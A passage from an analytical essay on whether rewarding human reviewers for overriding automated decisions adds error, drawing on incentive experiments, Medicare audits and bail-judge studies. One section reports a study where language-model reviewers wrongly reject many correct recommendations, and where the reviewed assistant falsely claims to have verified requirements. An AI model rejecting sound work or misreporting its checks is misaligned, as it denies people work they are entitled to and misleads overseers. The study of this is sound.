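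Fear of reversal discourages weaker judges from departing from earlier rulings. In Levy's model, losing parties appeal more often when a judge departs from those rulings, and the higher court always finds the right answer. A judge who doubts her own reading is safer following precedent, because fewer appeals mean fewer chances for anyone to discover her mistakes.

Levy finds that careerist judges contradict earlier rulings even more if the people who decide on promotion always learn the right answer. A weak judge's mistakes then come to light whether the judge follows earlier rulings or contradicts them, so contradicting them carries no extra risk of exposure. A hospital that audits acceptances as well as overrides therefore shouldn't assume that the audit will discourage radiologists from overriding to show off. It would probably do better to make accuracy matter to them directly, because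 a judge who cares about both accuracy and reputation uses a cut-off between those of judges who care about only one.

#### When reputation encourages agreement

Concern for reputation can reduce overrides as well as increase them. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) presents a model in which managers with no private information about their own ability follow the herd, and those with enough of it go against the herd too often. A newly qualified radiologist who doesn't know how they compare with the tool might therefore defer to it, while a confident colleague might contradict it.

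Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, describe how a manager who wants to seem a fast learner exaggerates the importance of their own information at first, but eventually becomes too reluctant to change course when new information arrives. A reviewer who behaved like this might override on weak evidence in the first months and later keep overriding the same kind of case after the developer had fixed the fault.

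As with bonuses, the balance between rewards and penalties matters. Yoon (2007), in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, finds that people with free but relatively poor information go against others if the reward for being right is larger than the penalty for being wrong. Stressing the penalty more leads them to imitate others instead.

These models assume rational people in simplified settings, so they show that needless dissent can be a sensible career move, but not how common it is. Levy makes a testable prediction that, among judges who contradict earlier rulings, those with stronger career concerns should have more of their decisions reversed. The equivalent prediction for reviewers of automated decisions is that overrides by people who are up for promotion would be correct less often.

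### From reward to added error, premise by premise

The main argument that rewards for intervening add error has four premises:

1. The reward gives the reviewer more for a correct override than it takes away for a wrong one.
2. The reviewer responds by overriding at a lower probability of error.
3. Before the reward, the reviewer's threshold was already right for the costs of the two mistakes, or too low.
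4. The reviewer's sensitivity stays the same.

If all four are true, review does more harm with the reward than without it, because the extra overrides are expected to do more harm than good and nothing else has changed to offset them.

Anyone can check the first premise by reading the scheme. It holds for a flat bonus, a minimum override rate, and any bonus for correct overrides that comes with a smaller penalty, or none, for wrong ones. Praise usually satisfies it too, if colleagues hear about the correct overrides and nobody follows up on the others.

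The second premise is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the reviewer and the size of the reward. A radiologist with a strong sense of duty may ignore a £2 bonus. The premise holds if reviewers intervene more often when in doubt, even if they don't calculate probabilities.

The third premise is often false where organisations introduce rewards, because they do so when they think reviewers accept too many automated decisions. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example expects a reprimand for any wrong override and would pay £2 to avoid it. The reprimand works like a penalty and raises the threshold to 3/4. The reviewer then catches only 7% of errors, and the error rate after review is 9.4%. A £2 bonus for correct overrides, which did harm in the original example, would correct this existing bias by bringing the threshold back to 1/2 and the error rate down to 8.8%.

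#### How much better the checking has to be

The fourth premise is the weakest. People who introduce these rewards usually want reviewers to look harder, and a reviewer who does may get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. It is unclear whether sensitivity would rise enough to make up for the lower threshold.

In the worked example, the £2 bonus puts the threshold at 1/4. d′ would have to rise from 1.5 to about 1.98 to keep the error rate at 8.8%. The reviewer would then catch 67% of errors instead of 24%, but would also overturn 6.1% of correct recommendations instead of 1.3%. d′ would have to reach 1.71 with a £1 bonus and 2.33 with a £4 bonus.

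If a check consists of several independent and equally informative looks at a case, d′ grows with the square root of the number of looks. To raise d′ from 1.5 to 1.98, the reviewer would then need about 74% more evidence per case, which would only cancel the effect of the lower threshold. With the same extra checking but no bonus, the threshold would be 1/2 and the error rate would fall to 7.1%.

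The comparison is different for a reviewer who currently approves everything unread, and so has the same 10% error rate as the system. If the £2 bonus led this reviewer to start checking with a d′ of 1.5, the error rate would rise to 11.2%, even though the reviewer would now catch half the system's errors. The reviewer's d′ would have to exceed about 1.75 for checking to lower the error rate.

#### Whether the bonus pays for closer checking

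A bonus gives the reviewer a stronger motive to check. The table shows how much more the reviewer earns per case, on average, by checking with a d′ of 1.5 instead of approving everything, and how much more again by raising d′ to 1.98. All four schemes pay £1 for a correct final decision.

| Addition to the £1 | Threshold | Gain from checking at all | Gain from closer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1.2p | 1.7p |
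| 50p for any override | 1/4 | 4.5p | 2.8p |
| £2 for a correct override | 1/4 | 9.0p | 5.6p |
| £2 for a correct override, £2 penalty for a wrong one | 1/2 | 3.5p | 5.2p |

The bonus for correct overrides makes checking over seven times as profitable as it was without a bonus. This is the best argument for such bonuses, and assuming fixed sensitivity excludes it. Paying only for correct overrides also gives the reviewer twice as much incentive to check more closely as a flat bonus that produces the same threshold. But adding an equal penalty for wrong overrides preserves almost all of that incentive and keeps the threshold at 1/2. The penalty weakens the incentive to start checking, which matters if the reviewer currently approves everything.

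Closer checking also takes effort, while lowering the threshold takes none. Under the £2 bonus, a reviewer whose d′ stays at 1.5 earns an extra 3.1p per case by overriding more readily. Improving d′ to 1.98 earns another 5.6p per case, but if that isn't worth the extra time and concentration to the reviewer, only the threshold moves. A radiologist who needs several more minutes per scan is unlikely to find 5.6p worth it. An employer could raise all the payments in proportion, which would strengthen the motive to check closely without moving the threshold any further, but it would cost the employer more.

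Some evidence suggests that pay can improve how people examine a case. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which people whose rewards depended on performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who received rewards at random. This supports the idea that incentives can affect sensitivity. But the experiment rewarded performance in general, so it doesn't show that a bonus for overriding would have the same effect.

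Holstein and colleagues also cite Ho and others, who found that performance pay improves the quality of online workers' output only in tasks where more effort produces better work. More effort can help some reviewers. A benefits officer who skims a file, for example, may find the system's mistake by reading all of it. Other reviewers have already learned all they can from the file, like a radiologist who has studied a blurred scan for ten minutes and still can't tell whether a shadow is blood. A bonus can still change that radiologist's decision, even though it can't make the scan clearer.

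## Tests of rewarding reviewers for departing from a recommendation or finding fault

Researchers have rarely varied reviewers' pay to see how it affects the way they treat automated advice. Holstein and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on AI-assisted decisions that did so, and it varied the reward for each correct decision. Their experiment comes closer to testing a reward for departing from a recommendation, but they paid the bonus for something slightly different.

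### A bonus for answering independently

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence on a four-level scale. They could accept that answer or choose a category themselves on a separate screen that no longer showed the system's answer. Time spent on that screen left less time for the remaining photographs.

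Three groups of 60 people could each earn up to £1.80, under different rules:

- **No bonus:** 6p for a correct answer, however the person reached it.
- **Uniform bonus:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if the person had used the answer screen.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for using the answer screen, but only on the 15 photographs where the system's confidence was below 50%.

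On the answer screen, people with the uniform bonus earned 6p for a correct answer, even if it matched the system's, and nothing for a wrong one. Unlike the bonuses that lower the threshold for overriding, this gave them no reason to reject an answer that was probably right. But people who agreed with the system could double their pay by going to the answer screen and entering the same category.

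#### Results by type of photograph

The researchers compared the system's answers with those of six earlier human annotators and picked ten photographs on which the system did better, ten on which the annotators did better, and ten on which they did about equally well. The selection rules imply that the system was right about all of the first ten, none of the second ten and half of the third ten, so half of its recommendations were wrong.

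| Photographs | Accuracy, no bonus | Accuracy, uniform bonus | Accuracy, targeted bonus | Accepted outright, no bonus | Accepted outright, uniform bonus | Accepted outright, targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System did better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People did better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
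| All | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |

The uniform bonus cut the share of recommendations people accepted outright from 50.5% to 13.0%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With the targeted bonus, accuracy rose by one point. Holstein and colleagues conclude that a uniform bonus misdirects effort and makes decisions worse, whereas a targeted one directs effort to the cases where people can add the most.

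The results for the photographs on which the system did better don't fit this account well. All of the system's recommendations for these photographs were correct, and people with the uniform bonus accepted far fewer of them than people without a bonus, yet were more accurate.

Many people probably agreed with the system and entered its answer themselves, which would explain much of this. Anyone who accepted one of these recommendations got the photograph right, so we can use the table to estimate the accuracy of the people who went to the answer screen. It was about 30% without a bonus and 77% with the uniform bonus. These were hard photographs, on which at least four of the six annotators had disagreed, and a 3p bonus is unlikely to have made people more than twice as good at recognising them.

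Holstein and colleagues measured how often people went to the answer screen and then gave the system's answer. The rate was 17.3% without a bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 45.4% with the uniform one. Some participants said they did this for the money.

Gaming explains only part of that increase. Without a bonus, people who agreed with the system could accept its answer, so mostly those who doubted it used the answer screen. The uniform bonus also brought in people who had no doubts, and many of them would have matched the system's answer even if they had worked it out honestly. Either way, the share accepted outright doesn't reliably show how many answers people changed. An organisation that counted every visit to the answer screen as an intervention would greatly overestimate how often its reviewers disagreed with the system.

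#### Which findings survive a check of the statistics

The accuracy differences are reported as highly significant, but the statistics behind them are inconsistent. For the uniform bonus, Holstein and colleagues report an effect size (d) of −0.10, meaning the two groups' averages differed by a tenth of the standard deviation between individuals. They report a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of −6.0. With 60 people in each group, t should be roughly d multiplied by the square root of 30, or about −0.55. A t of −6.0 would ordinarily require about 7,000 people per group.

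The appendix suggests that the 7,000 arose because the test treated the sum of the participants' weights as the number of participants. Participants completed different numbers of photographs, so Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people whose scores were more precise. A person who completed n photographs and got a share p of them right received a weight of n/(p(1 − p)). For someone who got 64% of 25 photographs right, that is about 109, and sixty such weights add up to roughly 6,500.

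This is an easy mistake to make. The documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics library, warns that its weighted t-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size. Holstein and colleagues don't name their software, so the exact cause is uncertain. But d and t are inconsistent whatever the cause, and treating the weights as measures of each score's precision, as a meta-analysis would, also gives a t of only about −0.65.

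The last column below shows t, recalculated from the published effect sizes with 60 people per group. After Holstein and colleagues' correction for two comparisons, a result is significant if t is above about 2.3 or below about −2.3.

| Compared with no bonus | d | Reported t | t with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uniform bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
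| Accuracy where the system did better, uniform bonus | 0.13 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy where people did better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Accepted outright, uniform bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Accepted outright, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Matching the system on the answer screen, uniform bonus | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |

There is strong statistical evidence that both bonuses made people accept fewer recommendations outright, and that the uniform bonus led more people to enter the system's answer themselves. None of the accuracy differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, including the gain of more than seven points that Holstein and colleagues treat as their central result. The uniform bonus could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as five points or raised it by as much as three. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one reported would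 take about 1,600 people per group.

One behavioural result is also weaker than it looks. Where people did better than the system and its recommendations were wrong, the uniform bonus reduced outright acceptance only from 22.1% to 15.4%, with a recalculated t of −1.5. The large, clear reduction came where the system was right. The bonus was meant to stop people accepting bad advice, but people without a bonus already rejected most of it.

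The 13.0% figure probably exaggerates the overall drop. It is lower than the figure for any of the three types of photograph, which couldn't happen with an ordinary average. The formula gives more weight to people who accepted very few or nearly all recommendations, so someone who accepted one in 25 counts for about six times as much as someone who accepted half. A simple average of the three types gives 21%.

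Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort rather than by making people try harder in general. They cite the fact that accuracy rose significantly on the photographs with a bonus (from 52.4% to 53.7%) but not on the others (from 78.6% to 79.6%). Gains of 1.3 points and 1.0 point are too similar to support that distinction. People with the targeted bonus did accept far fewer recommendations on the photographs that carried it (10.1%, compared with 45.2%), but they could also see that the system had low confidence on those photographs.

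#### Speed and accuracy

People with the uniform bonus completed 26.9 photographs on average, those without a bonus 25.4 and those with the targeted bonus 23.6. The test for differences in the number completed didn't use the weights. The targeted bonus also increased the mental effort people reported.

Multiplying these averages by each group's accuracy gives about 17.0 correct answers with the uniform bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. The uniform bonus therefore produced the most correct answers in five minutes, despite having the lowest accuracy. If the system's answers had been used for the photographs that people didn't reach, all three groups would have finished with about 18.6 correct answers out of 30. On this evidence, an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers and a backlog of cases would have little reason to prefer one scheme over another.

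The experiment therefore supports one premise of the argument against rewards for intervening, that reviewers respond to them, even when only a few pence are at stake. It can't show that such rewards add error, because it didn't pay more for disagreeing than for agreeing. The system was also wrong half the time, so rejecting its advice was less likely to be a mistake than it would be with most systems.

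### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, has paid reviewers for finding fault on a much larger scale. It hires private firms, called Recovery Audit Contractors, to check hospitals' claims and reclaim payments for unnecessary care. Hospital staff, not an algorithm, decide whether to admit a patient, but the review resembles that of an automated decision because the payment stands unless an auditor challenges it. A wrong override takes money from a hospital for a stay that the patient needed.

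The auditors earn a contingency fee, which is a share of the payments they correct. They have to return the fee if the hospital wins on appeal, and they earn no fee for correctly leaving a claim alone.

An auditor whose finding is overturned returns the fee but pays no penalty. Suppose a finding is worth $1,000 to the auditor, who thinks there is only a 30% chance that the stay was unnecessary. If hospitals appeal half of all wrong findings and always win, challenging the claim earns an average of $650. Even if hospitals appealed every wrong finding, the average would be $300, compared with nothing for leaving the claim alone. The restraints on the auditor are the cost of reviewing claims and defending appeals, and any fear of losing the contract.

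According to RTI's *Medicare billing audits*, the auditors also largely choose which claims to examine, using their own statistical analyses. Where the rules on medical necessity are vague, their clinicians decide case by case. An auditor could use this freedom to concentrate on the stays whose necessity is easiest to dispute.

But choosing which claims to review can also make auditors' findings more accurate. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, notes that auditors target the claims most likely to contain an error, because those earn them money. If half of the targeted claims are wrong, an auditor can do more good than harm with much less skill than if the claims were selected at random. At the programme's peak, auditors examined 4% of hospital admissions and reclaimed 1% of Medicare's payments for inpatient care.

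#### What the audits achieved

To estimate the programme's effect on admissions, Shi compared neighbouring hospitals that had different auditors, before and after a large expansion in 2011. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of admissions that auditors examined reduced admissions by 2%, and the effect persisted after the audits became less frequent.

She estimates that every dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24 to $29. Of the savings from an additional audit, 89% came from admissions that hospitals no longer made and 11% from payments that auditors reclaimed. Hospitals spent an extra $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly in a single spike when the programme expanded.

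Savings alone don't show that the auditors were right, because they include any payment that an auditor wrongly reclaimed and the hospital didn't recover. They also include the money saved when a hospital, worried about an audit, decides against a necessary admission. Shi therefore looked for harm to patients.

She used a 2013 rule that stopped these auditors from examining any visit that lasted past two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so their admissions were more likely to be audited. After the rule took effect, hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, and up to 25% fewer of those with conditions of medium severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

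This is fairly strong evidence that the threat of audit mostly prevented admissions of little value, because whether someone arrives just before or just after midnight should have little to do with how ill they are. Return visits are an incomplete measure of health, though, because a patient sent home might suffer for longer or see a family doctor without coming back to a hospital.

In Shi's model, a hospital has an uncertain estimate of how much each patient would benefit and admits those whose estimate is above a cut-off. Audits raise the cut-off by making borderline admissions less profitable. They also give hospitals more reason to buy technology that makes the estimates more accurate. In practice, hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to adopt software that checks patients' records against insurers' rules, and the fall in admissions after midnight came mainly from hospitals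 that already had it.

Financial pressure can lead people to invest in better judgement, which weakens any argument that assumes their sensitivity is fixed. But the evidence for this is about the hospitals under review, not the auditors who earned a fee for each fault, so it doesn't show that the fee made auditors better at telling necessary stays from unnecessary ones.

#### Appeals and true errors

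Shi's results also don't measure how many of the auditors' findings were wrong. Auditors challenged stays after the patients had been treated, so a wrong finding cost the hospital money but didn't directly affect the patient's health. Auditors could have made many wrong findings even if hospitals responded by cutting only admissions of little value.

The success rate of hospitals' appeals can't establish how often the findings were wrong, because hospitals choose which findings to contest and a reversal may reflect only a different reading of vague rules.

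Medicare also measures payment errors through its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme. Officials draw random samples of claims and check whether Medicare paid them in line with its rules on coverage, coding and billing, according to AAPC's *Medicare Compliance & Reimbursement*. They look for underpayments as well as overpayments. Because the samples are random, officials can use them to estimate how often the original payments were wrong. Shi cites an official estimate that up to 13% of Medicare spending goes on unnecessary or improperly billed care.

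That figure covers all Medicare spending, whereas the auditors select suspicious claims. Even an accurate figure for all claims wouldn't show what share of the auditors' findings were correct. Measuring that share would require a blind second review of the findings.

Shi compared hospitals that had more and less aggressive auditors, but all of the auditors earned contingency fees, so the comparison does not isolate the fee's effect on accuracy. A test of the fee would need to compare them with similar auditors on fixed pay.

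### Wrong interventions without a reward

Reviewers make wrong overrides even when they gain nothing by intervening, so an organisation that introduces a bonus for intervening can't blame it for every wrong override that follows. It needs to know how many there were before the bonus.

#### Adjusting predictions for accuracy pay

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had scored in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended score from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose nearly identical recommendations from the two sources and told participants that each source was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

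A group of 108 people had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them. Everyone's bonus depended only on accuracy, so nobody earned anything just for making a change. The researchers picked one of the 20 predictions at random and paid 15 Swiss francs if it was within five percentiles of the pupil's true score, with smaller amounts for larger errors. The recommended score was already filled in, so accepting it took the least effort.

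Participants still changed 63% of the recommendations. Their predictions were wrong by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't make changes. The difference is small, about 3%, and a different set of pupils might have given a different result, since everyone judged the same 20. But the changes didn't improve accuracy overall, and participants who could make them were more confident in their predictions (48 on a 100-point scale, against 41).

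Participants also changed recommendations slightly less often when the error was large. They changed 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Picking the same number of recommendations at random would have caught slightly more of the large errors. Participants' changes were also smaller when the error was large, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 when it was small.

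The nine facts may have given participants too little information. Participants had the same information as the model, so they had no independent way to recognise a pupil whose score was far from what the facts suggested. They also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations unchanged. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with information the model lacks, might do better. They add that experts might rely on good recommendations less than these students did, and so lose more accuracy.

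The participants had a direct financial reason to leave a recommendation alone unless they could improve it, but they changed it most of the time. Paying for accuracy removes the financial incentive to override, but it doesn't correct a person's mistaken belief that they can do better. The participants also received no feedback, so they had no chance to learn that their changes weren't helping.

#### Language models as reviewers

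Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and these reviewers can also reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which they had to accept or reject an AI assistant's restaurant recommendation. One user, for example, wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the customer reviews shown to the models included one that revealed the failure.

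Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer, while keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. In some versions the assistant gave no account, and in some it gave a four-step summary. In others it went through the requirements one by one and claimed to have checked each. In the longest version it also specifically claimed to have verified one requirement again, which was false whenever the restaurant failed that requirement.

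The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the account contained, and they nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant had failed to meet. With longer accounts, they also rejected more of the correct recommendations. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with either of the two longest ones.

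The models' sensitivity hardly changed, with a d′ of 2.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end, but their threshold for rejecting fell. If a wrong rejection is as bad as a missed error, a reviewer with these rates and no account does more good than harm only when more than 28% of the recommendations are wrong. With a long account, that figure rises to about 38%. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with half of all recommendations wrong, adding the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a wrong rejection.

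Results differed widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. Rejections also rose sharply for models from Google and MiniMax, but changed little for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The five models differ in size, developer and training, so the experiment can't show why some changed less than others.

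Some of the wrong rejections were partly due to how the evidence was presented. In half of the tests, the customer reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and in about 60% of the wrong rejections in those tests, the model's stated reason was that the reviews didn't identify the restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's wrong rejections with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names added, the three susceptible models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed. They often treated a requirement as failed when no customer review had confirmed that the restaurant met it.

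Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to the claims of checking and not to length alone, since the longest account produced no more wrong rejections than the next longest. This result is evidence against length as the whole explanation, but the longest account also contained the most emphatic claim of checking, so it is also evidence against a simple link between such claims and suspicion. Testing a long account with no claims of checking would better separate the effect of length from the effect of the claims.

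The experiment didn't reward the models for rejecting recommendations. But the models were told that they were independent quality-control reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. The experiment also included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would respond to detailed accounts in the same way.

An organisation that used Qwen as a reviewer would have trouble using the model's confidence to filter out its mistakes. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Google's model was about 16 points less confident in its wrong rejections than in its correct acceptances, so a person could recheck its less confident rejections first.

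## How accurate overrides are in courts and child protection

Bail judges, probation officers and call workers on child-protection hotlines regularly override risk scores. None of the reviewers in the studies below earned anything per override, so the studies measure how accurate overrides are without a reward and can't show how a reward would affect that accuracy.

### Bail decisions in one American city

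In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to give bail judges a risk-assessment algorithm. The judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

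For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two risk scores, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommends detention only for people with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases. The report also contains facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report, before a hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes.

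Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

#### Estimating hidden outcomes

A judge may override because she disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match it, even if she released more or fewer people than it recommended. The comparison therefore measures something close to sensitivity, separately from the judge's threshold.

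The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so some of the outcomes needed for this comparison are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes from differences between judges. The court's shift system assigned defendants to judges effectively at random, but some judges released just over 70% of their defendants and others more than 95%.

The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. If a judge released everyone, every defendant's outcome would be observed, so the line's value at that point, 14.7%, estimates the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released.

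They repeated this for defendants at or below each of a range of risk scores. They estimate a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, who were about 84.5% of the total. A judge who released 84.5% of defendants therefore did worse than the algorithm if more than 13.8% of those she released committed misconduct. She did worse than chance if more than 14.7% did, because that is the average rate for all defendants and people released at random would be expected to match it.

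#### What the comparison found

After adjusting for chance in each judge's record, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than random release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

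The comparison with the algorithm is more certain than the comparison with random release. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

Such algorithms aren't especially hard to beat, either. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites a survey of six pretrial tools. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well they separate risky defendants from safe ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

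Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, as Angelova and colleagues infer, but it would raise the number of offences and missed court dates. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have done so.

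On these figures, 15 of the 170 people the judges detained, or 9%, would have committed misconduct, so the people they detained were safer on average than the people they released. But given the margin of error, the true rate for the detained group could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

#### Harsh and lenient overrides

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of override precision, assuming, as before, that a recommendation to release is right if the defendant would commit no misconduct and a recommendation to detain is right if they would.

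| The algorithm recommends | Share overridden | Misconduct if released | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detention** | 54% | about 29%, from observed outcomes | about 71% |
| **Release** | 12% | about 9%, estimated | about 9% |

By this standard, judges were mostly right when they released people against the recommendation (lenient overrides) and mostly wrong when they detained people against it (harsh overrides). Overall, about 37% of overrides replaced a wrong recommendation. The 9% is uncertain, but even at the top of its plausible range, the combined figure would be below half. So if needless detention and misconduct are equally bad, the judges' overrides added errors because of the harsh ones.

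Someone who thought misconduct was more than about two and a half times as bad as needless detention would want to detain everyone in a group with a 29% risk, so they would disagree about the lenient overrides. They would still object to most of the harsh overrides.

Some of the harsh overrides may not have been deliberate. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail the judge set. In some of those cases, the judge may have expected the defendant to pay and go home.

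#### How the better judges differed

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. They called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous, since it would include a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse. Still, the high-skill judges as a group lowered the misconduct rate by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5 points.

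The two groups overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so the city couldn't have identified its best judges by how often they intervened. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and only barely so, which means it could be due to chance.

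The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The predicted decisions were equally good for both groups and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, so the other things they considered must have helped. The low-skill judges' real decisions were worse than their predicted ones, which suggests that the other things they considered mostly added noise.

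According to the reports, low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct well. Low-skill judges were less likely to detain people with aggravating factors, such as posing a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to set money bail.

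Low-skill judges also seem to have reacted more to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The extra detentions were concentrated among people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall. The release rate fell by 5.6 points for low-skill judges and rose by 0.2 points for high-skill judges, although the difference between the groups is not quite statistically significant.

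#### What the results assume

The method assumes that the straight line still holds at a release rate of 100%, which no judge reached across all defendants. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the researchers had ignored the differences between judges and assumed the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

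But the line doesn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only to the most lenient judge at each score and used best- and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The method also assumes that judges are trying to do what the law requires. A judge who cared only about violent crime might look unskilled on a measure that includes missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers counted just one kind of misconduct, whether missed court dates, new arrests or arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half.

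These checks make it hard to dismiss the main result for this city. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override algorithms, but that there is still little evidence about when overriding them makes decisions better or worse.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Judges who detain more people after a shocking case may be misjudging the risk, but they may also be protecting themselves. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) suggests that such a case could increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, making leniency riskier for them. The study itself examines whether a recommendation to be lenient makes leniency less risky for judges.

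In spring 2011, Kentucky already used a checklist to classify defendants as low, moderate or high risk. Court staff could tell the judge the risk level when describing the case by phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges grant low-risk and moderate-risk defendants what Albright calls lenient bail, meaning release without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The checklist stayed the same, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

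Before the law, judges set lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half. But it also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, so the recommendation may not have caused the whole increase.

To allow for this, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared judges' decisions there before and after the law and estimated that they had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases just below the border with high risk. Only about 16% of those cases received lenient bail, so the increase amounts to five or six percentage points.

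She also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could easily see without a label that these people were low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

#### Why a recommendation might reduce blame

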